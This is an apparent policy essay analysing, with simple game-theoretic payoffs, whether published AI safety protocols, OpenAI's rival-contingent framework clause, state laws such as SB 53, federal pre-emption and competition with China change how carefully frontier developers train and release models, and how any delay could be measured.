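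Suppose two developers are racing, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will be careful. Being careful has an expected payoff of 2 and going fast has one of 2.5, so both go fast, even though each would prefer that both were careful. If published protocols raise that confidence to 80%, the expected payoff is 3.2 for being careful and only 2.8 for going fast, so both slow down without being threatened.

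However, a developer planning to go fast also gains by persuading its rival to be careful, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a reason to publish an impressive protocol and ignore it. A protocol should change a rival's mind only if ignoring it would be difficult or if somebody would notice. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had really delayed training, because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts.

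Publication can also intensify competition. A developer that thought its rival was probably careful might read the rival's protocol, find that it commits the rival to almost nothing, and speed up.

Trust is harder when a developer has more rivals. If it has five, and one fast rival is enough to reduce its payoff to zero, it needs at least a 2/3 chance that all five are careful. If the rivals choose independently, each must be careful with a probability of about 92%.

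The result changes if going fast against a careful rival yields 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release a new model wins most of the customers. Going fast is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival is careful and 2 rather than 0 if the rival goes fast. Even complete confidence in the rival's protocol gives the developer no reason to be careful, since it can then expect 5 from going fast.

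A penalty can restore the incentive to be careful. If a developer that goes fast incurs a penalty P with probability d, its expected payoff against a careful rival falls to 5 − dP. Being careful is better only if 5 − dP is less than 4, so dP must exceed 1. With a 25% chance of detection and punishment, the penalty must exceed 4.

But an expected penalty just above 1 isn't enough for a developer that distrusts its rival. It must exceed 2 for being careful to be better even against a fast rival. Between 1 and 2, publication and penalties complement each other. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

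If one point is worth tens of millions of dollars, SB 53's penalties are far too small to do this by themselves.

It isn't certain which version is closer to the real race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few weeks is worth that much, the version with a payoff of 5 seems more realistic. Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also support that version. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He would have less need of Congress if he expected rivals to follow Anthropic's public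 example.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A developer can also publish a conditional promise to be careful, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but it still linked to the 2025 announcement when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and no newer version is publicly known.

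In the announcement, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework also covers a rival that only develops such a system. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what has happened, which would be difficult for an unreleased model. It must also share information showing that its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

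In the two-developer example, this clause makes trusting the other developer less risky. Suppose it lets a careful developer recover enough ground against a fast rival to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In the original version of the game, the average payoff from being careful is then 3p + 1, and the developer should choose to be careful if p is at least 1/2, rather than at least 2/3. A company might therefore make a stronger promise with the clause than without it. But if one company defects, the public gets weaker safeguards at both.

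The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, because two developers with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not use that to justify relaxing its own further. But a third developer with no such clause could keep lowering its standards, and the others could then lower theirs as long as each judged that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

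When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of the safeguards on rivals' models. A rival's weak protections could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. This influence may matter more than a formal change, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when it happens. OpenAI could fix this by publishing how rivals' models affected each decision to release a High or Critical model.

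Google DeepMind and Anthropic also make some decisions that depend on competitors. In all three cases, what one company publishes about its safeguards can affect how careful another company is, so false or exaggerated claims could do harm well beyond the company that makes them.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

The Trump administration regards China as the most important competitor. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended limiting AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. By then, Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation.

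In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible restrictions on federal funding for states with onerous ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration still needs a court to strike these laws down or Congress to override them. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override (pre-empt) existing and future state AI laws.

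On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend states' AI development laws for three years. Illinois still enacted its own frontier AI law a month later.

The best argument for pre-emption is that complying with many versions of a rule costs more than complying with one. Bommasani and colleagues favour state action but consider harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers. Even small differences can be expensive if a company needs lawyers to check whether an incident is reportable under ten states' definitions.

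So far, the states have weakened this argument by copying each other's laws, since one protocol could probably satisfy all three. Singer and Phillips-Robins also point out that California's emergency services office can accept reports filed under similar federal rules instead of separate state reports. If Congress created a comparable reporting system, companies wouldn't have to file twice.

Federal pre-emption might not end the duty to publish. According to CSIS, the June draft shares the state laws' core elements, including the requirement to publish a safety framework. If Congress passed it in that form, companies would save some paperwork and the duty would become national. A law that blocked the state laws without replacing them would be much worse for accountability. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption and wants his own principles to be the minimum standard.

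### Competition with China

Some argue that American rules slow American developers while Chinese competitors carry on. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would be about 12% to 23% of that lead, which is enough to take seriously.

Anthropic's delay hurt the company more than it hurt the United States. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If one American developer waits while another continues, the first may lose customers, but the country's lead doesn't necessarily shrink. Only a rule that slowed all the leading American companies would shrink it.

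Publication is also a poor example of such a rule. A company can write its protocol while it trains the model, and it can reuse most of the document for the next model. The report on each model is due by the day of release, so finishing it late could delay a launch by a few days, which is much less than six weeks.

Some safety measures protect the American lead. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve the security of the model's weights. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a new frontier model, Chinese developers could close most of a 12-month gap without training a model themselves. Publishing a promise to protect the weights gives China little help, though the promise is useful only if the company keeps it.

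The US government has also restricted American sales more than any publication law does. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A safety protocol doesn't restrict who can buy a company's model. The government evidently accepts some loss of foreign business when the danger is serious enough.

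Critics reasonably complain that the state laws miss some foreign competitors. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. This leaves DeepSeek with less paperwork than OpenAI. The difference could also help American companies sell to cautious foreign buyers, if those buyers care about such tests and can trust the results.

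Chinese developers are also regulated. China requires a security assessment before a public chatbot launches, mostly to control what it says, and no American state requires such approval. China also has its own documents on frontier safety. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, which resemble American capability thresholds. That September, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

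These documents weaken the claim that safety frameworks burden only Western companies, but they don't refute it. The national framework is guidance, and a laboratory's framework doesn't bind commercial developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no published protocol in June 2026. In the two-developer example, an American company would therefore have little reason to think a Chinese rival is more likely to be careful. It would need to see the rival's own promises and some evidence that the rival keeps them.

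### What would show an effect

Companies have kept releasing models since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, while Google released four. The law hasn't stopped frontier development, but these launches don't show whether it delayed them by a few days.

Release dates alone will probably never show whether publishing safety protocols delays releases. Suppose a developer's releases come 50 days apart on average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and publication adds five days. A researcher would need about 390 releases before the law requiring publication and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. A delay of 25 days would be much easier to detect, requiring about 16 releases on each side. Even then, the researcher would have to rule out other causes,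 which in 2026 included a major hacking incident and several voluntary pauses.

The studies of mines and workplaces avoided this problem by comparing organisations that a rule covered with similar ones that it didn't. This is difficult with frontier developers, because only a handful are near the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois won't provide a comparison group either, since the companies their laws cover already have to comply with California's.

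Comparing launch dates across places might help more. If a developer launched a model in other states or countries weeks before offering it in California, and gave California's reporting rules as the reason, that would be fairly direct evidence that the rules delayed the launch. The company's explanation would matter as much as the dates, because lawyers could have other reasons for holding a product back.

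The best test of how these laws affect investment would be a surprise court decision striking down one of the state laws. If the law had been a serious burden, shares in the developers it covered should rise compared with those of similar technology companies. Most of Google's value comes from other businesses, so Anthropic's listing makes this test more useful than it would have been a year ago. A single decision would still be weak evidence if it came on the same day as other important news.

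The easiest evidence to collect would come from the companies themselves. For each new model, a developer could record when the model and its safeguards were ready and when the required documents were finished. If the documents were usually ready first, publication didn't usually delay launches. Companies could confidentially give a regulator these dates and the hours staff spent on the documents, and the regulator could publish an average without revealing any company's schedule.
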